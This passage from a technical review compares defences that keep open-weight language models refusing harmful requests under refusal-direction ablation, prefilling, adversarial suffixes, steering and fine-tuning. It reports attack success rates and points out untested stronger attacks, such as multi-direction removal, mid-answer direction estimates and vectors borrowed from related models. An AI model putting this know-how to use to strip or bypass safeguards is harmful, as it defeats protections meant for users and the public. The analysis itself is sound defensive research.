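| With random ablation | 0.0% | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 2.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |

Random ablation by itself made the model immune to ablation and nearly immune to code-formatted requests, so the protection transferred to a quite different kind of attack. But it didn't protect against prefilling. The model answered 83.7% of prefilled requests, about as many as after refusal training alone. Someone who tested this model only with ablation would have called it robust, even though anyone with the weights could have broken it by typing the first words of the answer.

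The latent-trained model has the opposite profile, with an attack success rate of 0% under prefilling and 91.0% under ablation. These results show that a model can resist either attack without resisting the other. The two models share a base model and went through the same tests, so differences in the judge or the requests can't explain the contrast.

Neither component alone brought the success rate of suffix attacks much below the refusal-trained model's rate. The fall from 62% to 50% could easily be noise, because the test used at most 100 requests and the refusal-trained model's rate had a standard deviation of 8 points across three runs. With both components, the rate fell to 2%. A plausible explanation is that a suffix both weakens the refusal signal and steers the model into an agreeable opening, so a model has to withstand both effects. Yu and colleagues found that ReFAT lowered the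 success rate of suffix attacks without any prefix training, but only to 13.3% on the same base model.

Xie and colleagues also tried re-estimating the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Ablating the trained model's own refusal direction then succeeded 75.8% of the time, which they attribute to unstable estimates. This is weak evidence about ReFAT, because they changed one part of DeepRefusal and did not run ReFAT itself. Prefilling also succeeded 76.2% of the time against this variant, which suggests that the training as a whole had gone wrong.

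### Adaptive attacks and steering

Several of these attacks adapt to the target model. GCG follows the model's gradients, PAIR revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, and own-vector ablation recomputes the direction after training. Human-written templates, code-formatted requests and borrowed vectors stay the same whatever the defence. Yu and colleagues do not specify whether the direction in their affine edit came from the released model or the trained one, so their most impressive result might depend on a borrowed vector. Neither group designed an attack around its own defence, such as searching the trained model for whatever signal had replaced the refusal direction. Neither group tested harmful fine-tuning, which Xie and colleagues state is out of scope.

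Neither group tested activation steering as an attack, in which a vector is added at varying strengths. ReFAT might resist moderate steering, since its training subtracts the full difference vector, but stronger steering would move the activations beyond the range covered in training. DeepRefusal's robustness is harder to predict. Its training sets the coordinate along the refusal direction to zero, but Yu and colleagues found that harmless requests in Llama-3 8B are not centred near zero. Steering a harmful request to the harmless average would therefore put the model in a state not covered by DeepRefusal's training.

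### More than one refusal direction

If refusal has several directions, an attacker could remove one that was never removed during training. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports multiple refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. It uses optimisation, rather than averaged activations, to find a cone, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few mutually perpendicular vectors where no weight is negative. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The paper tests this by ablating 256 directions sampled from each cone, one at a time, and measuring how often the model then answers harmful requests. It reports working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested.

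In response, Xie and colleagues attacked Llama-3 8B with directions built by the cone method and with another derived from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests. These attacks succeeded between 46.8% and 90.6% of the time on the released model, and at most 1.3% of the time after DeepRefusal. The result is encouraging because training against one direction evidently protected against others. But each attack removed a single direction, and the experiment did not test removing a whole cone at once, which an attacker could do.

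In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving hate speech or crime and of questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma-2 9B and some pairs nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them strongly enough made the model refuse nearly all requests, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. This supports the idea of a shared signal, but the experiments only steered models towards refusal, and an attacker needs to steer them away from it.

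Their ablation results give less support to the single-direction view. On requests that covered the different kinds of refusal, removing any one of the 11 directions overturned at most 14.1% of refusals in Gemma-2 9B, 39.1% in Llama-3 8B and 73.5% in Qwen 7B. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds overturned 81.1%, 69.5% and 87.1% respectively. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a large common component. If a direction is computed from a narrow sample of requests, a defence trained against it may leave the common component exposed, and an attack that uses it may make a weak defence look strong.

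### Refusal without a change in perceived harm

The shared-mechanism argument also depends on jailbreaks working by moving activations along the refusal direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) question this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed formatting between the request and the answer. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while just before the answer they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

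To check that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", which is consistent with that direction promoting a refusing tone without changing the model's assessment of harm.

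Yu and colleagues measured activations only for successful jailbreaks and near the point that determines whether the model refuses, which weakens the evidence from alignment. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones there simply because the model complies with both. The experiment that reset the refusal coordinate is less open to this objection because it changed the outcome rather than only observing it.

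The separation may even help the defence. If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact, a model trained under ablation could learn to refuse based on that signal. Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that this would work better against some prompts than others. They used the harmfulness signal to classify prompts that had already jailbroken the models, and correctly identified 91% to 100% of those with optimised suffixes as harmful, but only 42% to 75% of those that relied on persuasion. In the remaining cases, the persuasive wording had apparently changed the model's assessment of harm as well, so a model that relied on this signal would have no basis for refusing. Neither ReFAT nor DeepRefusal has been tested on those persuasion prompts.

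## Longer and more varied refusals as a defence

ReFAT and DeepRefusal edit a model's activations during training, whereas two other studies changed only the text of the refusals in the training data. Ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, so a model may learn to produce them through one concentrated signal, which ablation can remove. Longer or more varied refusals might spread that signal out.

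### Extended-refusal training

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then briefly justify the refusal on ethical grounds. For example, a model trained on these refusals explains what email spoofing is before refusing to say how to fake the sender of an email. The training set pairs about 4,300 harmful requests with such refusals, which average 111 words, and about 5,700 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

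The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on this set, then attacked the fine-tuned models with permanent ablation. For each model, they computed candidate directions at every layer and at the last five tokens of the prompt, and removed them one at a time. They kept the direction that lowered refusal most while leaving at least 70% of responses coherent. The table gives scores on 550 harmful questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before and after ablation.

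| Model | Refusal score | Coherent responses after ablation | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, as released | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B, extended refusals | 100.0% → 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, as released | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100.0% → 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, as released | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% | 60.9 → 59.6 |
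| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100.0% → 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Ablation lowered the released models' scores by 78 to 80 points and the three extended-refusal models' scores by at most 9.1. It also lowered general-knowledge scores by about five points in two of the extended-refusal models. The third, Qwen2.5-3B, lost almost no general knowledge and still scored 90.9%, so damage to the model can't explain its result. However, the coherence limit restricted the attack. Directions that lowered the refusal score further also tended to lower MMLU scores, so an attacker willing to accept a worse model might remove more refusals.

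Abu Shairah and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on each part of the refusal separately. After ablation, the model trained only on the explicit refusals scored 17.8%, compared with 81.1% for the one trained on the overviews and 86.2% for the one trained on the justifications. The explicit-refusal model serves as a control, showing that more safety training of the usual kind gives almost no protection against ablation. The benefit must therefore come from what the longer responses contain.

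### What the refusal score measures

The 81.1% is odd because the training data for that model contained overviews and no refusals, but the scoring explains it. The main judge, Qwen2.5-14B, was told to decide whether a text is safe or unsafe, and its instructions do not mention refusing. A harmless overview therefore counts as a refusal, and gibberish can too. In one example from the paper, the ablated extended-refusal model responds to a question about credit card theft with general remarks about card data, followed by strings of digits.

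Gibberish alone can't account for the results, since at most about 11% of responses were incoherent. Harmless overviews could account for much more, and the score doesn't distinguish them from refusals. This distinction may not matter much for preventing harm, because a general overview gives an attacker little help, but it matters for the claim that refusal survives ablation. The edited model may have lost its refusal and kept only a tendency to open with something harmless, in which case an attack that got past the opening could succeed.

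A second judge, Llama Guard 3, scored the three ablated models similarly, between 89.3% and 94.6%. Abu Shairah and colleagues report that the judges differ by at most 4 points, but their figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B differ by 7.4. Llama Guard also classifies text as safe or unsafe, so its agreement doesn't show that the models refused.

Extended refusals are also harder to evaluate because of their length. The shortest one in the training data has 67 words, so cutting responses off after a few dozen words would often leave only the overview, which would be scored as safe. Checking for an apology in the opening words would cause the opposite error, with a proper extended refusal counted as a successful attack. A fair test would need to let responses finish and then score separately whether the model declined and whether it gave harmful help. The training also changed the length of ordinary answers.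 On 1,000 general prompts, the average rose from 236 to 439 words for Qwen2.5-3B but fell from 183 to 93 for Llama-2, and the researchers could not determine why.

### Jailbreak prompts and further training

The October 2025 revision of the paper includes results on five sets of harmful or adversarial prompts, with responses scored by WildGuard, a model that detects harmful responses and refusals. DAN is a family of role-play prompts, and the TrustLLM set contains prompt injections, which are instructions inserted to override the model's usual behaviour. The table gives attack success rates without ablation, before and after extended-refusal training. For WildGuardTest, it includes only the adversarial prompts.

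| Model | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7% → 1.3% | 8.1% → 1.6% | 6.5% → 5.3% | 17.8% → 14.0% | 3.3% → 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.7% → 2.7% | 13.8% → 7.2% | 40.4% → 21.4% | 90.5% → 44.1% | 22.8% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.7% → 9.3% | 13.4% → 8.1% | 40.1% → 22.0% | 93.8% → 41.0% | 39.0% → 10.3% |

Every attack success rate fell, though WildJailbreak prompts still worked more than 40% of the time on both Qwen models. It is less clear that the longer refusals caused the drop. The researchers tested the model trained only on explicit refusals under ablation but not against jailbreaks, so these results cannot be compared with ordinary refusal training on the same requests. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, ordinary refusal training alone produced most of the protection against human-written jailbreaks. The jailbreak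 prompts used to test the longer refusals also came from existing collections and were not optimised against the trained models.

Extended refusals also seem to reduce the damage that fine-tuning on harmless data does to safety training. Abu Shairah and colleagues trained the released and extended-refusal versions of Qwen2.5-3B for one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 general instructions and answers. The released model's refusal rate dropped substantially within a few hundred steps, while the extended-refusal model still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after 1,400 steps. The paper doesn't test fine-tuning on harmful data, which would be a harder test.

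The paper doesn't test a prefilling attack either, although a model that has learned to refuse after a paragraph of text might resist one. The closest evidence is one example in which the prompt told the model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase. The extended-refusal model wrote most of the phrase and then refused, whereas the released model went on to help. But the neutral overviews in the training data are unlike the opening of a harmful answer, and DeepRefusal needed training on harmful openings to withstand prefilling. The paper also doesn't measure over-refusal, which could explain some of the lower attack rates.

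### Varying the first word of a refusal

Labunets offers an explanation of why the wording of refusals might affect how easily ablation removes them. During training, the loss on the first token of a refusal has this gradient with respect to the last layer's activations:

g = Wp − w_r

Here p is the list of probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, W is the matrix of token output vectors, and w_r is the output vector for the refusal's first token, r. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal opens with "I", as in "I'm sorry", every example pushes activations towards the same vector, while varied openings push them in different directions.

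To measure how concentrated the result is, Labunets takes the activations for each harmful request, subtracts the average for harmless requests, and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix M. The stable rank of M is

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of M, largest first. The numerator is the total squared length of the rows, and the denominator is the part of it that lies along the single direction that captures the most.

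Suppose four requests give the rows (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 40. Almost all of that, 36, lies along the first axis, so the stable rank is 40/36, or about 1.1. If the rows are instead (3, 3), (3, −3), (3, 3) and (3, −3), the total is 72 and at most 36 lies along any one direction, so the stable rank is 72/36, or 2.

Stable rank can also be calculated for the openings in a training set, where it equals the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common first token. Forty refusals that all begin with the same token have a stable rank of 1, and eight openings used five times each give 8. If 30 of the 40 begin with "I", the value is 1.3, however varied the other ten are. A few unusual refusals therefore barely raise the stable rank, which depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common token.

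Activations vary much less than refusal openings can. In OLMo-2 1B, the only model Labunets studied in depth, the stable rank of activations across several sets of 60 harmful prompts was only about 1 to 3.

Labunets then trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals for each copy had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each used equally or almost equally often. To compare models with similar refusal rates, Labunets stopped training each copy at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. As the number of first tokens rose, the stable rank of the activations also rose, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals.

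At its peak during training, the effect of ablation was to lower the refusal rate by 55 percentage points (22 of 40 questions) in the model with 8 openings and by 37.5 points (15 questions) in the model with 16. A difference of seven questions between two training runs is modest evidence, and even the model with 16 openings lost more than a third of its refusals at the worst point. In both models the effect peaked early and then declined, so the comparison also depends on when training stops.

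A test on the unmodified model showed the same pattern. Labunets assembled sets of 80 harmful prompts whose refusals in the source dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation increased harmful answers less. But the sets contained different prompts, so more varied subject matter could explain both effects. The chemistry experiment avoids this problem, though it added refusals of harmless questions to a model that had already been safety-trained. It is not yet known whether rewriting the original refusals of harmful requests would help as much.

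Labunets' account fits the results for the separate parts of an extended refusal. In the examples that Abu Shairah and colleagues print, overviews and justifications open by naming the topic, so their first words vary from request to request, while plain refusals tend to open with an apology. After ablation, overviews and justifications scored above 80%, while plain refusals scored 17.8%. But the scoring problem would produce the same pattern, because overviews and justifications are harmless text whether or not the model refuses.

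### Spread-out signals and stronger attackers

Evidence that training with these defences spreads out the refusal signal does not establish that ablating one estimated direction will fail. Even if that ablation fails, an attacker may still succeed by removing several directions or steering the model's activations.

Labunets measured directly how spread out the refusal signal was, using stable rank. Abu Shairah and colleagues inferred it from how much ablation shrank the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations at the last layer. The distance shrank by 37.8% in the released Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13.4% after extended-refusal training. A spread-out signal would explain the smaller reduction, but so would a signal still concentrated in a direction the attack failed to find.

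There is better evidence that single-direction ablation fails, at least if harmless overviews count as a failure of the attack. Abu Shairah and colleagues searched every layer and several token positions, but they took all their candidate directions from the prompt. An extended refusal comes after the overview, and the signal that triggers it may appear only then. An attacker who knew about the defence could estimate a direction from activations partway through the answer, but nobody has tested this.

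Neither study removed several directions at once. That is an obvious next attack on a defence that spreads refusal over more directions, especially since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found several that control refusal even in ordinary models. In the example with a stable rank of 2, removing one direction leaves half the squared length, and removing a second leaves nothing. Labunets points out that such an attack is useful only if the model still works afterwards and the directions carry over to new requests. The study estimated its single vector from the same prompts that it attacked, so it did not test even that vector on new requests. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

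Neither study tested activation steering as an attack either. There is some reason to expect the defence to work against it. In the first numerical example, the average row is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Ablation along the first axis leaves the same rows if the harmless average is at zero. A model that could still recognise harmful requests from the second coordinate would withstand both edits. But an attacker could also steer more strongly or choose a vector that includes the second coordinate, and the ablation results do not measure how much of either change these models could tolerate.

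## Decoy signals that mislead the search for the refusal direction

Nearly every ablation attack described so far starts by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The earlier defences try to make the model refuse even after the attacker has removed the resulting direction. Two methods from 2026 instead corrupt the estimate of that direction. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) adds a second, much larger difference between the activations on harmful and harmless requests, so that the subtraction mostly finds the decoy. AMRA (Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases) replaces the refusal signal with random vectors.

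### How a decoy neuron works

Each layer of a language model contains a block of thousands of neurons. In most current models, a neuron compares the activations with two reading vectors, combines the results into one number, and adds a writing vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) pick a few neurons whose output is weak, then set both reading vectors to the refusal direction and the writing vector to a decoy direction u at right angles to it. In the basic version for Llama-3 8B, they edit one neuron in each of nine layers.

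Let a be the coordinate of the activations along the refusal direction, after the layer's usual rescaling. The edited neuron then adds

s·g(a)·u, with g(a) = βa²σ(βa)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s and β are positive constants. For large positive a, σ is close to 1 and the output grows with the square of a. For negative a, σ is close to 0 and the neuron adds little. Harmful requests therefore get a large push along u and harmless ones a small push, while the refusal coordinate itself stays as it was.

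The curved response matters because rotating the refusal signal is not enough on its own. When Muhamed and colleagues tried rotation alone, ablation still succeeded 68% of the time, because an attacker who recomputes the averages finds the new direction as easily as the old one.

### A decoy in two dimensions

In the earlier example, the model refuses when the refusal coordinate is above 1, with harmful requests at 3 and harmless ones at −2. Without a decoy, the difference between the two averages is (5, 0), where the first number is the refusal coordinate and the second is the coordinate along u, so the attacker recovers the refusal direction exactly. A decoy neuron with β = 1 and s = 2 pushes harmful requests by 17.15 along u and harmless ones by 0.95. The difference becomes (5, 16.2), which is 73 degrees away from the refusal direction.

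Muhamed and colleagues prove an upper bound on the overlap, measured by cosine similarity, between such an estimate and the refusal direction. The bound is the refusal signal in the difference divided by the amount by which the decoy's strength exceeds that of everything else in the difference. In the example, the bound is 5/(16.2 − 5), or 0.45, and the actual overlap is 0.30. The proof assumes that the decoy is at right angles to everything that causes refusal, but the method ensures this only for one estimated direction per layer.

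Ablation can still work when the overlap is small, because the amount it subtracts grows with the decoy. The table shows what happens to a harmful request in the example when an attacker either ablates the tilted direction or subtracts the whole difference vector, which is a form of activation steering.

| Harmful request | Before the edit | After ablation | After subtracting the whole difference |
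|---|---|---|---|
| Activations with the decoy | (3, 17.15), refused | (−2.09, 0.65), answered | (−2, 0.95), answered |
| Activations without the decoy | (3, 0), refused | (2.74, −0.85), refused | (−2, −16.2), answered |

Ablation fails only in the second row, where the activations do not carry the decoy. This could easily happen in a real network. Ablation acts at every layer, so it removes the decoy early. If later layers then add a new refusal signal, ablating the tilted direction removes little of it. Muhamed and colleagues generally got better results with decoys placed before the layers that produce refusal, which fits this explanation.

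Steering works in both rows because the difference vector still contains the full gap of 5 along the refusal direction, however large the decoy is. Steering also moves the second request far outside the normal range along u, which might garble the answer. Muhamed and colleagues did not test steering, so it is unknown whether real models with decoys resist it.

Placing the decoy at right angles to refusal is also not enough in practice. With random decoy directions, ablation of Llama-3 8B still succeeded 72.3% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues instead tune the decoy directions on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests while keeping the model's other weights fixed. During tuning, they repeatedly simulate the attack on the defended model and penalise any change in its output. Other penalties preserve refusals and ordinary answers, and one makes the model refuse from the first word, since it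 could otherwise learn to open with "Sure" and refuse halfway through the sentence. Ablation succeeded 43.2% of the time without the simulated attack and 41.8% of the time without the first-word penalty.

One tuning run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a run uses 30 to 450 times less compute than the defences that retrain a model, but they made 30 runs for each main model to choose the settings.

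### Three levels of ablation attack

Muhamed and colleagues tested DDO on Llama-3 8B against three attacks of increasing strength. Standard ablation estimates the model's own vector at each layer and removes it. Automated search with Heretic tries 200 weight edits and keeps the most successful. In repeated re-estimation, the attacker removes the first vector, estimates a new one from the ablated model, removes both, and continues for up to eight rounds.

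The table gives attack success rates, and the figure for re-estimation is from its most successful round. The RepBend defence retrains a model to reshape its activations on harmful requests. The eight-reader version of DDO uses several groups of neurons that each read a slightly different direction, to make the decoy signal harder to remove with a single vector.

| Llama-3 8B | Standard ablation | Automated search | Repeated re-estimation |
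|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8% | 82.3% | no result |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| DDO, basic | 1.8% | 18.0% | no result |
| DDO, eight readers | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% |
| DDO, eight readers, retuned | 0.6% | 19.3% | 75% |

All of these defences perform very well against standard ablation, which succeeds less than 7% of the time against ReFAT and latent adversarial training. However, automated search breaks those two almost as often as it breaks the undefended model. DDO does much better, reducing the attack success rate from 88.7% to 18.0%, but RepBend clearly outperforms it.

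Repeated re-estimation removes most of the difference between the defences. Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO's 65% as comparable to the 58% of the best trained defence, which is fair because their ablation tests used only 100 to 159 requests and a difference of 7 points could be chance. But the undefended model reached 73% in the same test, so neither defence helped much by this measure. The retuned version of DDO did no better than no defence. These rates come from a single judge, Llama Guard 2, while the other two columns average three judges, so the drop from 85.1% to 73% in the first row does not mean the stronger attack works less well.

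The extra attack rounds lower the quality of the model's answers. On the undefended model, the attack success rate reached 73% in the first round, and the model still scored 7.47 out of 10 on MT-Bench. On the eight-reader model, the success rate reached 65% only in the fifth round, when the score had fallen to 6.17. On the retuned model, it reached 75% in the eighth round, but the score of 2.95 meant the model was hardly usable. In the rounds where the retuned model's score stayed above 6, the attack succeeded at most 52% of the time. ReFAT shows why both numbers matter. The attack's success rate on it was 3% after one round, but its MT-Bench score had dropped to 2.46, so the attack probably failed more because it damaged the answers than because the model refused.

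An attacker can also remove several directions at once instead of over several rounds. Against the basic version of DDO, this attack succeeded 4% of the time with one direction, 29% with eight, and 79% with 32. Standard ablation of the undefended model succeeded 80% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues give no quality scores for these attacks. For 16 directions, they report 39% success in this experiment but 5% in another with one decoy neuron per layer, and they do not explain the difference.

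Collecting more data does not help the attacker. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of requests used to estimate the refusal direction from 32 to 1,024 per group, standard ablation succeeded between 6% and 12% of the time, with no upward trend. The decoy makes the estimate wrong on average, so with a larger sample the attacker only estimates the wrong direction more precisely.

An attacker might do better with a different kind of estimate, because the overlap bound applies only to attackers who work from differences between harmful and harmless activations. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of Heretic on recent models, notes that refusal directions found by optimisation outperform those computed from averages. A search for directions that control refusal would be unlikely to select a decoy that has no effect on it. Brugere and colleagues describe further attacks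 that match the spread of the activations as well as their averages. Muhamed and colleagues tested none of these attacks.

The paper does test attackers who try to find the edited neurons and switch them off. Ablation then succeeded at most 17% of the time. This is surprisingly low, because the paper acknowledges that the edits leave a recognisable pattern in the tested models' weights, and a model without its decoy neurons is nearly the original one. The paper describes ways to disguise the pattern, but these models did not use them. The three simple search rules tested failed, but a more careful search may well succeed.

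### Other models and jailbreak prompts

Muhamed and colleagues applied DDO to six model families. The table's three results columns show, before and after the edit, the success rate of standard ablation, the share of harmful requests that the model answers without any attack, and the share of harmless XSTest questions that it answers in full.

| Model | Standard ablation | Harmful requests, no attack | Harmless questions answered |
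|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85.1% → 1.8% | 3.8% → 0.4% | 94.8% → 91.6% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 5.0% | 98.0% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% → 8.0% | 8.5% → 6.2% | 94.8% → 100.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 66.5% → 0.0% | 1.3% → 2.1% | 80.4% → 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% → 0.0% | 40.6% → 5.7% | 94.0% → 92.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% → 2.0% | 26.1% → 0.3% | 96.8% → 90.8% |

Seven other models with up to 24 billion parameters gave similar results, so the protection against standard ablation isn't limited to Llama-3. Over-refusal rose by at most six points. But the paper reports automated search and repeated re-estimation only for Llama-3 8B, so the table covers only standard ablation, the weakest of the three attacks.

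The Mistral result is also hard to interpret. On 100 harmful requests without any attack, a keyword check found refusals in 58% of the original model's responses but only 18% of the edited model's. On a similar set, the judges rated just 5.7% of the edited model's responses as harmful, so most of its responses must have been neither recognisable refusals nor harmful answers. The keyword check may have missed refusals with unusual wording, or the model may have become evasive. If it became evasive, the 0.0% under ablation would be weak evidence that refusal had survived.

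Against jailbreak prompts, DDO had mixed results on Llama-3 8B. Optimised suffixes (GCG) succeeded 27.7% of the time on the original model and 1.7% with the decoys. For model-written jailbreaks (PAIR), the success rate fell only from 55.1% to 37.5%. The six trained defences also compared had PAIR success rates of 30.0% to 43.6%, so DDO is about average. Human-written templates and genetic search succeeded only 2.9% and 0.4% of the time on the original model, so they are weak tests of any defence.

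Muhamed and colleagues suggest that suffixes suppress the same signal as ablation and that the decoy neurons restore some of it, while rewritten prompts get around refusal through their meaning. The experiment does not test this explanation. It is also unclear from the paper whether the suffixes were optimised against the defended model. Suffixes succeeded against ReFAT 30.6% of the time here, compared with 13.3% in its developers' own tests, so results for suffixes evidently vary a lot between set-ups.

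### Refusal aliases

AMRA, the method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), hides the refusal signal by replacing it with random vectors. It first finds the directions that account for most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the output of a weight matrix. It then edits the matrix to write a random vector, the alias, wherever it would have written one of those directions. Later layers would not process the alias correctly, so a second edit adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream to make their outputs match the original ones as closely as possible. The method needs no fine-tuning.

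Truong measured the effect with a refusal score, where higher values mean more refusal, and apparently recomputed the attacker's vector for each defended model. On Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma-2 9B, ablation lowered the score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The improvement on Gemma is large, but the attack still partly succeeded.

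It is unclear how many harmful requests the ablated models would answer. Truong reports a success rate of 1% with aliases on a set of harmful requests, but the undefended models scored only 2%, so these figures probably describe unablated models. The Llama-3 result is also odd, because the undefended model kept more than half of its refusal score after the attack, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed nearly all of the same model's refusals. Either Truong's attack was weaker or the score doesn't track refusals well.

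As a side effect, the edit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.2% to 68.8% on Llama-3 and from 56.2% to 33.6% on Gemma-2, where the settings search had chosen a larger edit. Truong acknowledges that the study's main limitation is testing only one attack, and that an iterative search might get past the aliases. There is some reason to expect this, because simple rotation failed in the DDO experiments and replacing one direction with another is a similar operation. Brugere and colleagues later included AMRA, but not DDO, in a wider re-test that also scores answer quality.

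### Attackers who have the original model

Both defences assume that the attacker has never had access to the undefended model. Truong states that AMRA is pointless otherwise, because an attacker can ablate the original model instead. He therefore recommends AMRA to developers who have not yet released their weights. Muhamed and colleagues do assume that the attacker has full knowledge of how DDO works.

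The assumption is reasonable for a developer who edits a new model and publishes only the edited version, as long as the original never leaks. It fails for all the models in these experiments, since anyone can download the originals. Muhamed and colleagues also propose that hosting platforms apply DDO to models before passing them on, which would help only where no undefended copy is available elsewhere. Many attackers would not need to edit anything, because an audit cited in the paper found more than 8,600 openly available models with altered safety behaviour.

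Attackers often lack the undefended version of a model but have the public model it came from. For example, a company might privately fine-tune a public chat model and release only a version with decoys. An attacker could still compute a refusal direction from the public model. Refusal vectors transferred between the Llama 2 variants that Abbas and colleagues tested.

A decoy corrupts only the vector computed from the defended model itself, so a vector from a related, undefended model may work better against DDO. Muhamed and colleagues did not test this, so the 1.8% result may not hold against an attacker with access to a closely related model, even if the defended model's original version is secret.

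They also exclude fine-tuning, arguing that most people who strip refusals from open models use ready-made editing tools. Using those tools is the easiest attack, but fine-tuning isn't much harder for someone who has the weights. DDO changes a few neurons and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to slow fine-tuning. Prefilling is easier than fine-tuning, and neither Truong nor Muhamed and colleagues tested it.

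## Defences against fine-tuning, tested with ablation and prefilling

Most developers of defences against ablation did not test them against harmful fine-tuning. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), by contrast, trains a model to keep its safeguards after an attacker fine-tunes it, and SEAM (short for "self-destructive model") makes fine-tuning on harmful data ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked both defences with ablation and prefilling. They argue that attackers often only need to remove a model's refusals, not teach it anything harmful, because it already learned a great deal in pretraining.

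### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who holds the weights and can afford several hundred steps of fine-tuning, but not a large part of the cost of pretraining a new model. They leave jailbreak prompts out of their threat model. Training starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and minimises

λ₁·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ)

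Here θ is the current weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack drawn at random from a set. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain keeps the model's predictions accurate on harmless text and its activations close to those of the starting model. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two losses.

At each update, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps, measures L_TR on the copy, and applies the copy's gradient directly to the original weights. It uses the copy's gradient because calculating exactly how the original weights affect the result of all those steps may not be feasible.

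The choice of L_TR matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead made the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually hindered the attacker at every step. For refusal, they used a preference loss that favours refusals over harmful answers.

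TAR worked much better for hazardous knowledge than for refusal. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, the undefended Llama-3 8B scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while four other defences scored at least 61.3%. However, the TAR model also scored lower on general knowledge, at 54.7% compared with 67.3% for the undefended model. Against the refusal version, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Kuo and colleagues tested only the refusal version, so their results have little bearing on TAR's protection of hazardous knowledge.

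### How SEAM works

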